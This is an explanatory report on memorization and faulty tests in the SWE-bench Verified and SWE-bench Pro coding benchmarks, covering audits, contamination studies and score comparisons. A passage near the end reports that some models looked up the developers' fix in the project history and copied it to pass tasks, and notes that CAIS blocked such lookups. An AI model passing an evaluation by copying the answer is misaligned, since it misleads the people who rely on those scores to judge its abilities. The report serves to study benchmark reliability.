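### Responses from Anthropic and a SWE-bench author

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cited OpenAI's findings and reported similar ones. It saw "some signs of memorization" on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, even though it filters its training data. It concluded that memorization was not the main reason for the new model's higher scores.

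Anthropic describes one problem in which the model developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution without being asked for it. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference solution. But the model had already developed a solution of its own, so a patch that matches the reference doesn't prove that the model needed its memory to pass.

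SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press rejects the broader argument that benchmarks built from public data are invalid because models have trained on the answers. Scores on such benchmarks start near zero, which Press (2026) takes as evidence that models don't memorize the answers. The history of SWE-bench gives this argument some support. The models of 2023 had probably trained on many of the fixes, which were often years old, yet the best of them solved less than 5% of the original benchmark. Training on a fix is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce it.

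Low scores in 2023 are weaker evidence about the models of 2025, however. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, and for models trained after October 2023, that data could have included the benchmark itself and everything people wrote about it. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly memorized some of this material, since both could reproduce code from the tasks line by line.

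## How far did memorization raise the scores?

A model that has memorized a fix may also be able to work it out, in which case the memory adds nothing to its score. To measure memorization's effect directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the SWE-bench projects in its training data. That is very expensive for a leading model, so researchers look for tasks or conditions in which memory should help less.

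GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, or 400 tasks if OpenAI tested all 500. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had judged almost impossible. If it solved all 31 only because it had memorized the answers, it would otherwise have solved 369 tasks, or 73.8%. Memorization on those 31 tasks therefore raised the score by at most 6.2 points. The total effect of memorization could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or larger, because memorization may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

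### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, by researchers at Purdue University and Microsoft, tests how well ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic can locate bugs without seeing the code. Each model received a project's name and the text of an issue, and had to name the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes.

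OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%. On 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the paper's text gives a top score of 53%, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4. The researchers also tested the models on 200 tasks from the rest of SWE-bench and 217 mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects. The table shows the average score of the ten models, calculated from the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues that mention a file path or an import statement, which could reveal the answer.

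| Tasks | All issues | Issues without such hints |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

On average, the models did no better on newer issues from the 12 SWE-bench projects than on issues from other projects. This doesn't support the researchers' view that a bias toward those 12 projects explains much of the gap. The age of the issue seems to matter more. The models also did almost as well on the rest of SWE-bench as on Verified, so there is little sign that developers trained them specifically on Verified's 500 tasks.

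Memorization may not be the only reason the right file is harder to name for newer issues. Developers may have moved or added files since the model's training, and the 2024 review had removed unclear issues from Verified. Naming the file is also just the first step of a repair, and an agent with access to the code can find the file by searching. The 17-point gap between Verified and newer issues is good evidence of familiarity, but it doesn't show how many points memorization added to benchmark scores.

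The same paper also tested more directly whether models had memorized the fixes. The researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, had eight models write them again, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the result also appeared in the developers' fixed code. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. For o3-mini, it was only 3.6% on Verified. That model had named the right file for 68% of the tasks, so a model that can locate a bug evidently can't always reproduce the fix.

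The researchers also gave the models only the lines of code that come just before each change. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. The researchers didn't run this test on unfamiliar code for comparison, so it isn't clear how many of these sections were short enough to guess.

### The same task in separate sessions

Song tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 was recalling fixes by running each of nine Verified tasks in five separate sessions. The model saw the issue but none of the project's code. Identical patches across sessions would suggest recall, because patches the model reasoned out should vary a little, even with its randomness set to zero.

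For `django-11451` and `django-11099`, which also appear in OpenAI's published transcripts, Opus 4.6 wrote the same patch in all five attempts at each task, taking about five seconds each time with no visible analysis. All ten patches passed the hidden tests. None of the 35 attempts at the other seven tasks passed.

In six of those seven tasks, the model analyzed the problem first and its patches varied. The six include `astropy-13236`, the task from which Opus 4.5 had quoted code to OpenAI. For the seventh, `astropy-7606`, Opus 4.6 wrote patches that were nearly identical to each other but looked little like the gold patch. Song suspects that the model had memorized someone else's solution.

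The experiment detects recall well, but it doesn't measure how much recall adds to a score. The issues for both Django tasks already contain the fix or something close to it. Opus 4.6 had to recall the surrounding code, which a model receives in a normal test, so it would probably have passed both tasks without recall. The 35 failures are equally hard to interpret, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been given the code. Identical patches can also mean that a small bug has only one sensible fix.

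### Fixes that had disappeared from the code

A more direct way to estimate the effect is to compare tasks whose fixes a model probably saw in training with tasks whose fixes it probably didn't. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by checking whether each fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. AI companies usually train on recent copies of a project, so the model probably saw the fixes that were still there and not the ones that later changes had removed.

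The method has two stages:

1. The researchers check whether the model trained on the project at all. They give it the beginnings of code snippets that lead up to a rare word, and count how often it supplies that word. They then compare the count with what a model that had never seen the project would achieve.
2. They compare the gold patch with the project's code at the end of the training period. If every part of the patch has a close match, they flag the task. If the comparison is unclear, they put the later code in place of the gold patch and flag the task if the hidden tests pass.

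The researchers tested the method on open models whose training data is public. For StarCoder2, it flagged 98% of the Verified tasks whose fixes were in the training data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

Wu and colleagues then applied their method to the ten best submissions on the Verified leaderboard in October 2025. After they removed the flagged tasks, 174 remained for most models and 149 for GPT-5. The largest drop was for the OpenHands scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4, which had solved 352 of the 500 tasks (70.4%) but only 108 of the remaining 174 (62.1%). Its score fell by 8.3 percentage points, or 11.8% of the original score, which is the figure they report.

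Part of the drop comes from the remaining tasks being harder, not from memorization. Tasks that reviewers expected to take one to four hours make up 8% of Verified but 14% of the 174 remaining tasks. To correct for this, the last column below weights the success rate in each time category of the remaining tasks by that category's share of the full benchmark.

| Submission | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, original mix |
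|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| EPAM, Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| Average of the top ten | 73.4% | 67.0% | 70.2% |

The correction cuts the average drop from 6.4 points to 3.3. The remaining tasks may still be harder in ways that the time estimates don't capture, because a simple, correct fix is more likely to survive for years than one in complicated code that developers keep rewriting. But a model may have seen a vanished fix in an old copy of the project or in the pull request, in which case the comparison understates the effect of memory.

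The drops look much larger for tasks of one to four hours, at 20% or more for all ten submissions, but there are few such tasks. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 14 of 42 to 6 of 25, and two more solved tasks would have nearly closed the gap. The agreement among the ten submissions adds little evidence, because all were graded on almost the same small set of tasks.

Wu and colleagues also found that the effect had shrunk, from a relative drop of 42.5% for the best GPT-4 submission to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed in 2025. The relative figures exaggerate the change, because GPT-4 started from a much lower score. In percentage points, the drop was 9.5 for GPT-4, 4.1 for Doubao-Seed and 7.4 for GPT-5. The best score rose by 56 points between GPT-4 and Doubao-Seed while the drop did not grow, so memory of surviving fixes can't explain much of that rise.

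Having seen a fix also did not determine whether a model solved the task. All ten submissions solved 61 tasks whose fixes the models had probably not seen. They also all failed 30 tasks whose fixes the models probably had seen, and in 16 of those the main problem was that the models changed the wrong part of the code.

### Disguised projects

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the same tasks but changed their appearance. They reworded the issue, replaced the names in the project, reordered functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing its behavior. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent worked with the new names, and software translated its commands back into the original ones. The researchers ran the existing tests on the reordered and rewritten code to check that the bug was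 still there and everything else still worked.

The table shows the scores of three models on Verified, all with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
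| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, the scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its result does not apply to the whole benchmark. Rewording the issue made no difference to the scores of two of the three models, which suggests that they did not depend on recognizing its exact text.

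Most of the loss came from the new names, which could hurt even a model that had memorized no fixes. Programmers rely on names to understand what code does, so an experienced Django developer would also be slower if every familiar class were renamed. In `django-11999`, the agent wrote the same patch in both versions of the project, but it had more trouble finding its way around the disguised one and needed 217 steps instead of 37.

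Chen and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. These tasks were too new for GPT-5.4-mini to have seen in training. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which the researchers take as evidence that the disguise does not make tasks harder. But with so few tasks solved, a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, too few to distinguish confidently from chance.

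In another experiment, they asked models 144 questions about three projects that are not in SWE-bench. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7 but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by only about half a point, so the harm from unfamiliar names varies between models. Memorized SWE-bench fixes can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's loss, so part of the drop of 6.0 to 11.2 points on Verified probably comes from losing ordinary, legitimate knowledge.

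The same paper shows that recall was much more common than any measurable benefit from it. Before the main experiment, reviewers revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and recorded what the models could add. Every model showed signs of memorization in more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests in more than 18%. The drops in the scores were smaller, as one would expect if the models could have solved many of those tasks without remembering them.

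### Newly collected tasks

SWE-rebench and a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, use recent issues so that models cannot have trained on the fixes. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% on the SWE-rebench tasks, 29.5 points below its 46.8% on Verified.

Most of that gap could come from the choice of tasks. Verified consists largely of what Epoch AI calls simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects. Selection alone can have a large effect. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on the original SWE-bench, which covers the same projects and years.

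A fairer comparison would use old and new issues from the same projects, matched for difficulty and reviewed the same way. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* takes a step in this direction with 217 newer issues, but it used them only for recall tests and did not have agents solve them with access to the code.

### Verified scores after February 2026

Scores rose quickly again soon after OpenAI stopped reporting them. The table lists the main results. The three from September are from Vals AI, and the others are Anthropic's own figures. The last column shows how many tasks each model passed beyond 418, the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. Each model must have passed at least that many of the 82 faulty tasks.

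| Date | Model | Score | Tasks above 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 20 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 52 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 60 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 63 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 64 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 67 |

Mythos Preview scored 13.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier. Memorization was an obvious possible explanation for the jump, and Anthropic reported a test for it in Mythos Preview's system card.

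### Anthropic's memorization filter

Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the tested model had written it from memory. Claude looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or a distinctive comment that appears in both patches. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for long stretches of copied comments.

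Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model in the comparison. If either check flagged even one attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all the models and recalculated their scores. This also removed tasks that only the older models seemed to have memorized.

Because no cutoff is obviously right, Anthropic repeated the calculation across the whole range of probabilities. Its main cutoff, 0.7, removes 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. At that cutoff, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points on any of the three. Anthropic based its conclusion about memorization on this result and on Mythos Preview's gains on internal benchmarks that do not appear in any training data.

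If the lead shrank by the full 3.5 points, from 13.1 to 9.6, about two thirds of the improvement would remain, and the other third would be on tasks that the filter had flagged. On Verified, a lead of 13.1 points is about 66 tasks. A lead of 9.6 points on the 425 to 460 tasks left after filtering is 41 to 44 tasks, which is 22 to 25 fewer.

Anthropic's chart also shows that Mythos Preview did about equally well with and without the flagged tasks, while the older models did worse when those tasks were included. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve. Narrow tests could produce the same pattern. If a test accepts only patches that closely resemble the gold patch, every passing patch will look memorized, even if the model guessed the right details.

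The filter measures the difference between two models, so it can't show how much memory raised both of their scores. It may also miss memorization that leaves little trace in the text. For example, the auditor may not flag a patch if the model remembered only the parameter name `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself. Anthropic also did not say how often the auditor flags patches for tasks that a model cannot have seen.

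Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch announcement that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without the tasks that show signs of memorization, but it gave no adjusted scores.

### Why do scores exceed the ceiling?

OpenAI's audit implied that no model could fairly score more than 83.6%. Models may have passed that limit because they had memorized the answers, because they had become good at guessing hidden requirements, or because OpenAI had mistaken some hard tasks for impossible ones.

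Anthropic's filter can be used to partly test whether memorization explains Mythos Preview's score. The test assumes that nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without memorization and that the filter caught every memorized patch. Mythos Preview failed about 6% of the tasks, and the chart suggests a similar rate after filtering, or 26 to 28 failures. Any faulty task left after filtering would be one of those failures, so at most 28 could remain, and the filter must have removed at least 54. But it removed only 40 to 75 Verified tasks in total. If the true number is near 40, recognizable memorization can't explain the score. If it is near 75, memorization could explain the score only if about three quarters of the flagged tasks were on OpenAI's list. In either case, the model may have used memorized details that the auditor can't detect, such as a name.

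Some of the 82 tasks were probably hard but solvable, since OpenAI did not separate difficult tasks from impossible ones and o3 may have occasionally solved a few. But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it passed at least 24 of the 39 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges rated most severely. If the judges were right about those tasks, the model must have known or guessed something that was not in the issue, and difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

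Models could plausibly pass many of these tasks by guessing, including `pylint-4551`, where the function name is predictable. The weaker systems that Aggarwal and Hu examined passed almost a third of the tasks with unfair tests. But those systems may have memorized some of the same fixes, so their pass rate doesn't reliably measure guessing either.

The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. The audit probably set the ceiling on scores too low, and stronger models now infer many details that o3 missed. Memorization probably accounts for some of the rest, but the measurements so far don't show how much. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all reached about 96%, but this doesn't settle the question because all three companies could have trained on the same public code.

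Several kinds of data would separate the explanations:

- **OpenAI's list of the 82 tasks, with the reviewers' reasons.** Other engineers could then check which tasks are impossible without inside knowledge and which are only difficult.
- **Each model's patches from several separate runs.** A model that remembers an arbitrary name should use it nearly every time, while a model that is choosing among several reasonable names should sometimes pick another. A strong naming convention could also make guesses consistent, so this works best for names that nothing in the project suggests.
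- **Complete records of what each agent did.** These would show whether it found the answer in the project's later history or online instead of remembering or guessing it.
- **New tasks with equally narrow tests, written after the models' training ended.** No model could have memorized these. If models passed them about as often as they pass the old ones, skill at guessing would be enough to explain the high scores. If they passed far fewer of them, memory would be the more likely explanation.

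## Why did OpenAI recommend SWE-bench Pro, and who adopted it?

Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, when the best agents had already passed 70% on Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) predicted in *SWE-Bench Pro* that Verified would become less useful for improving coding agents within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI stopped using it five months after that prediction.

### How Scale AI built the benchmark

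SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Deng and colleagues kept SWE-bench's grading method but changed where the code comes from, how large the fixes are and how much information the model gets.

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps them private |
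| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI publishes scores but not code |

Deng and colleagues chose the code to prevent contamination. All 23 open-source projects have *copyleft* licenses, such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute a modified version must release its source code on the same terms. The researchers expect the legal risk to discourage AI companies from training on such code. The commercial part is better protected because other developers can't download its code.

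A license doesn't stop a web crawler from copying a page, though. Scale AI also put the 731 public tasks on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, so models trained later could have seen the tasks themselves. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on similar ones in the private held-out part, it would probably have seen some of the public ones. But Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, does not include held-out results.

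Deng and colleagues chose larger fixes for Pro to make the tasks more like professional work. They counted 161 tasks in Verified that require changing only one or two lines. For Pro, they left out trivial edits of up to ten lines, and the average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. They also allowed at most 100 tasks per project, so no project could dominate the benchmark as Django does in Verified.

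### Telling the model what the tests require

OpenAI's 2024 review discarded unclear tasks, but Scale AI tried to repair them. It started from pairs of consecutive *commits* (saved versions of a project's code) in which the second version fixed a bug or added a feature and came with new tests. Human writers then described the task in up to three parts:

- **A problem statement** in the style of a GitHub issue, based on the commit messages, the pull request and the original discussion.
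- **A list of requirements** for behavior that the tests check.
- **An interface**, where needed, that gives the names of the functions and classes the tests use.

One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every book. The model has to add Google Books as a backup source of book data. The requirements give the name of a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. They also require the code to log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several results for one book number. A similar list for `pylint-4551` in Verified would have given the model the required function name, `get_annotation`.

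These additions raise scores considerably. Without the requirements and interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. Detailed requirements also leave a model less to work out about what to build, so tests rejecting correct solutions may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

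The main weakness that Pro shares with Verified is that its tests come from each project's history, so they are fair only if Scale AI's writers noticed every unstated detail that the tests depend on. A fix of 100 lines has many more such details than a fix of five. Scale AI had people remove tests that were too broad or irrelevant, and ran each set of tests three times to find any that gave inconsistent results. Deng and colleagues still acknowledge that a correct solution may fail the original tests.

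### OpenAI's reasons

Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that Pro appealed first because its problems were "just bigger and harder", which left models much more room to improve. She also liked its range of projects, languages and types of problem.

OpenAI also ran its contamination probe on Pro. Its announcement said the cases it found were "significantly rarer and less egregious" than on Verified, and that no model reproduced a complete gold patch. Watkins described even less contamination, with perhaps a couple of models slightly familiar with one or two of the projects. The absence of complete patches is weaker evidence than it sounds, because longer patches are harder to reproduce in full. Pro's patches average over 100 lines, while the fix that Gemini 3 Flash recited for `django-11099` changes only two.

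OpenAI admitted that Pro was "not perfect", but its announcement doesn't mention any review of Pro's tests, even though unfair tests were one of its two reasons for abandoning Verified. Mia Glaese expected that Pro would eventually stop being the right benchmark too.

### From 23% to 80%

The table shows how scores on Pro's public part rose, with each model's Verified score for comparison. Scale AI measured GPT-5's Pro score, and the other figures come from the models' developers.

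| Date | Model | Pro | Verified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% | 74.9% | 51.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 80.0% | 24.4 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 80.8% | 27.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | – | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 87.6% | 23.3 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 93.9% | 16.1 |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | – | – |
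| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 88.6% | 19.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 95.5% | 15.2 |

Sources differ slightly on the last result. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 80.3% for Fable 5, while R&D World lists Fable 5 at 80.0% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. The difference amounts to about two tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the two models as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

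OpenAI's scores barely moved after December. GPT-5.5 scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.2, a gain of about 22 tasks, which is less than twice the standard error of a single score. Most of the later rise came from Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview scored 24.4 points higher than Opus 4.6. *How good is Mythos?*, a Substack analysis, estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, compared with a month or two on many other benchmarks, and warns that memorization may have contributed. Anthropic's memorization filter reduced the model's lead by at most 3.5 points at its main cutoff, so most of the gain is probably real.

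### Better models or better test conditions?

The starting figure of 23.3% came from a restrictive test. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and stopped each attempt after 50 turns or once it had cost $2. At high effort with the same limits, GPT-5 scored 25.9%. It scores 41.8% at high effort on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which allows 250 turns and sets no cost limit.

The same model therefore gained 18.5 points from more generous conditions. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that leading models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 18.5 points is about a third of that 57-point rise.

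GPT-5 had problems besides the limits. In the high-effort test, it failed 541 tasks, and in 394 of those it never submitted a patch. Deng and colleagues used a model to classify the failures, and it classified almost all of these 394 as incorrect tool use. A scaffold designed for GPT-5 can prevent some of these mistakes.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, measured this effect in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS ran every model with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2 and 54.7% with Codex. The much smaller GPT-5.4-nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, which is higher than GPT-5.4's score with Terminus-2. The original GPT-5's two scores differed by about 25 points.

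The choice of scaffold can even decide which company appears to be ahead.

| Tester and scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's developer | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 |
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 |
| Scale Labs, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4 by 7.2 |

Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent are both simple command-line scaffolds, yet the two models rank in opposite orders on them. Other test conditions may also have contributed to the difference. CAIS found that agents could look up the fix in the project's later history or on GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses. Scores may be higher in tests without these restrictions.

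Keeping the scaffold the same is more useful for comparing successive models from one company. In CAIS's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 5.3 points (about 39 tasks) higher than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's own figures differ by only 1.8 points on Pro, and on Verified Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower. At least in this case, scores on Pro reflected an improvement that scores on Verified did not.

### Why the same model scores lower on Pro

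Some commentators treated the gap between a model's Verified and Pro scores as a sign of contamination. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scoring 80% on Verified fell to about 23% on Pro, which it calls "a benchmark designed to resist contamination".

That comparison combines scores from different models. The 23% is the Pro score of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored about 75% on Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 80% on Verified and 55.6% on Pro. The old figure was easy to find because Scale Labs still says on its leaderboard page that top models score around 23%, even though the leader in the table below, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, has 61.5%.

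Even a correct comparison would not measure contamination. GPT-5's gap shrinks from 51.6 points to 33.1 when its Pro score comes from the test with looser limits and higher effort, even though its training data is the same. For Mythos 5, the gap is about 15 points. If the gap measured contamination, newer models would have to be far less contaminated than GPT-5, although the benchmark had been public for longer when developers trained them.

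Most of the gap could come from harder tasks. Deng and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as fixes involved more files. On some of Pro's public projects, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others the best models solved more than half. All of these projects have the same protection against contamination, a copyleft license, so scores can differ by 40 points for other reasons.

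Comparing scores on Pro's public and commercial parts comes closer to testing for contamination, because no outside developer could have trained on the commercial code. According to Scale Labs, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public part and 14.9% on the commercial part. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%, a difference that could be due to chance because there are only 276 commercial tasks. But the commercial scores may also be lower because company codebases are more complex, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the difference.

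### Who switched

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported scores on both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, but it featured Pro more prominently and mentioned the Verified score in a single sentence below the charts. By March 2026, *Introducing GPT-5.4* listed only Pro, and OpenAI published no Verified score for GPT-5.5 either.

Anthropic added Pro without dropping Verified. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card, lists results for both, and for versions of SWE-bench in other languages and with problems that include images. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* also covers both.

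CAIS began tracking Pro on its public dashboard because developers were moving away from Verified. Developers of open models used Pro too, and some kept using it after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes Pro among its coding benchmarks. The model's developers used mini-SWE-agent and changed the official test environment so that agents couldn't find the answers in the project's history.

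### Did OpenAI drop a benchmark it was losing?

When OpenAI announced its decision, Anthropic had the highest published score on Verified, 80.9% against OpenAI's 80.0%. Some people suspected that Anthropic's lead was the real reason for the change. *GPT-5.4 Launches to Mixed Reactions*, an article on the AI news site AIScroll, called OpenAI's failure to publish a Verified score for GPT-5.4 "tantamount to conceding the weakness".

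The host of Latent Space, by contrast, called the recommendation charitable because OpenAI was "not even close to SOTA" (state of the art) on SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's leaderboard supported this, with GPT-5.2-Codex at 41.0%, behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3%.

However, OpenAI's own figures put it first. In December it had claimed "a new state of the art" on Pro for GPT-5.2. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, OpenAI told reporters that the model scored 55.6%, compared with 52.0% for Opus 4.5 and 43.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini figure is identical to Scale AI's, so OpenAI may have compared scores from two different setups, its own and Scale AI's. Either way, OpenAI was recommending a benchmark on which it had publicly claimed the lead, and the host's reply doesn't rule out self-interest.

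But OpenAI had little to gain by hiding a deficit on Verified that was well within the noise. It already preferred Pro in December, when it was describing the benchmark as "more contamination resistant", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. The evidence it published in February also included examples of memorization by its own model.

If OpenAI did choose Pro to look better, the advantage was brief. In April, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported that Opus 4.7 scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Pro, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 20.1 points higher than GPT-5.4. OpenAI still published a Pro score for its next model, GPT-5.5, even though it was lower than both Anthropic models' scores.

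## Why did OpenAI withdraw that recommendation in July 2026?

Six weeks before OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, a start-up called Datacurve reported that SWE-bench Pro graded about a third of attempts incorrectly. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 Pro tasks at random and had ten agent configurations attempt each one three times, for 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Based on the model's judgments, Pro's tests accepted a wrong solution in 8.5% of attempts and rejected a correct one in 24%.

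Both figures must be shares of all attempts, because they add up to the third of grades that Datacurve considers wrong. False rejects were more common than false accepts, so Pro's scores for these agents were about 15.5 points too low on average. In one case, the developer had reorganized a private helper function while fixing the problem. An agent put the same logic directly where it was needed and failed because the tests imported a name that existed only in the developer's version. The test for `pylint-4551` in Verified has the same fault.

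The 24% is a rough estimate. All 30 attempts at a task face the same tests, so one bad test can produce many wrong grades. In the worst case, the sample is only as informative as 30 independent attempts, and the true rate could be from about 10% to 40%. The estimate also relies on the judgment of a model rather than a person.

Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result. It released the audit with DeepSWE, its own rival benchmark, where it used the same method and found wrong grades in only 1.4% of attempts. But it published the tasks, the attempts and the testing software, so others can check its work. Scale AI has a commercial interest too, since it sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

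Datacurve also found that Pro gave agents each project's full history, including the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix and copied it in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed. Copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

An even earlier warning, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. It describes an audit of 100 random tasks, with analyses by Claude. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the website software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require a wrong answer because Pro uses the developers'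 tests from before they fixed a bug that made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of".

### OpenAI's audit, step by step

OpenAI published its own audit on July 8. It covered the 731 public tasks and had three parts:

1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for every task. It flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They had the project's code and could run the tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
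3. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and OpenAI investigated their disagreements further. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any flaws in those tasks. As in the February audit, OpenAI reports no comparison group of apparently sound tasks.

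The engineers' count is also hard to interpret because it leaves out 37 of the 286 tasks, even though OpenAI says that "not broken" was not the most common human label for any of the 286. The engineers also rated severity, so they may have found only minor faults in those 37, but OpenAI does not explain the difference in its post.

### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four categories.

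- **Overly strict tests** are the narrow tests of the February audit under a new name. The helper function in Datacurve's example is a typical case.
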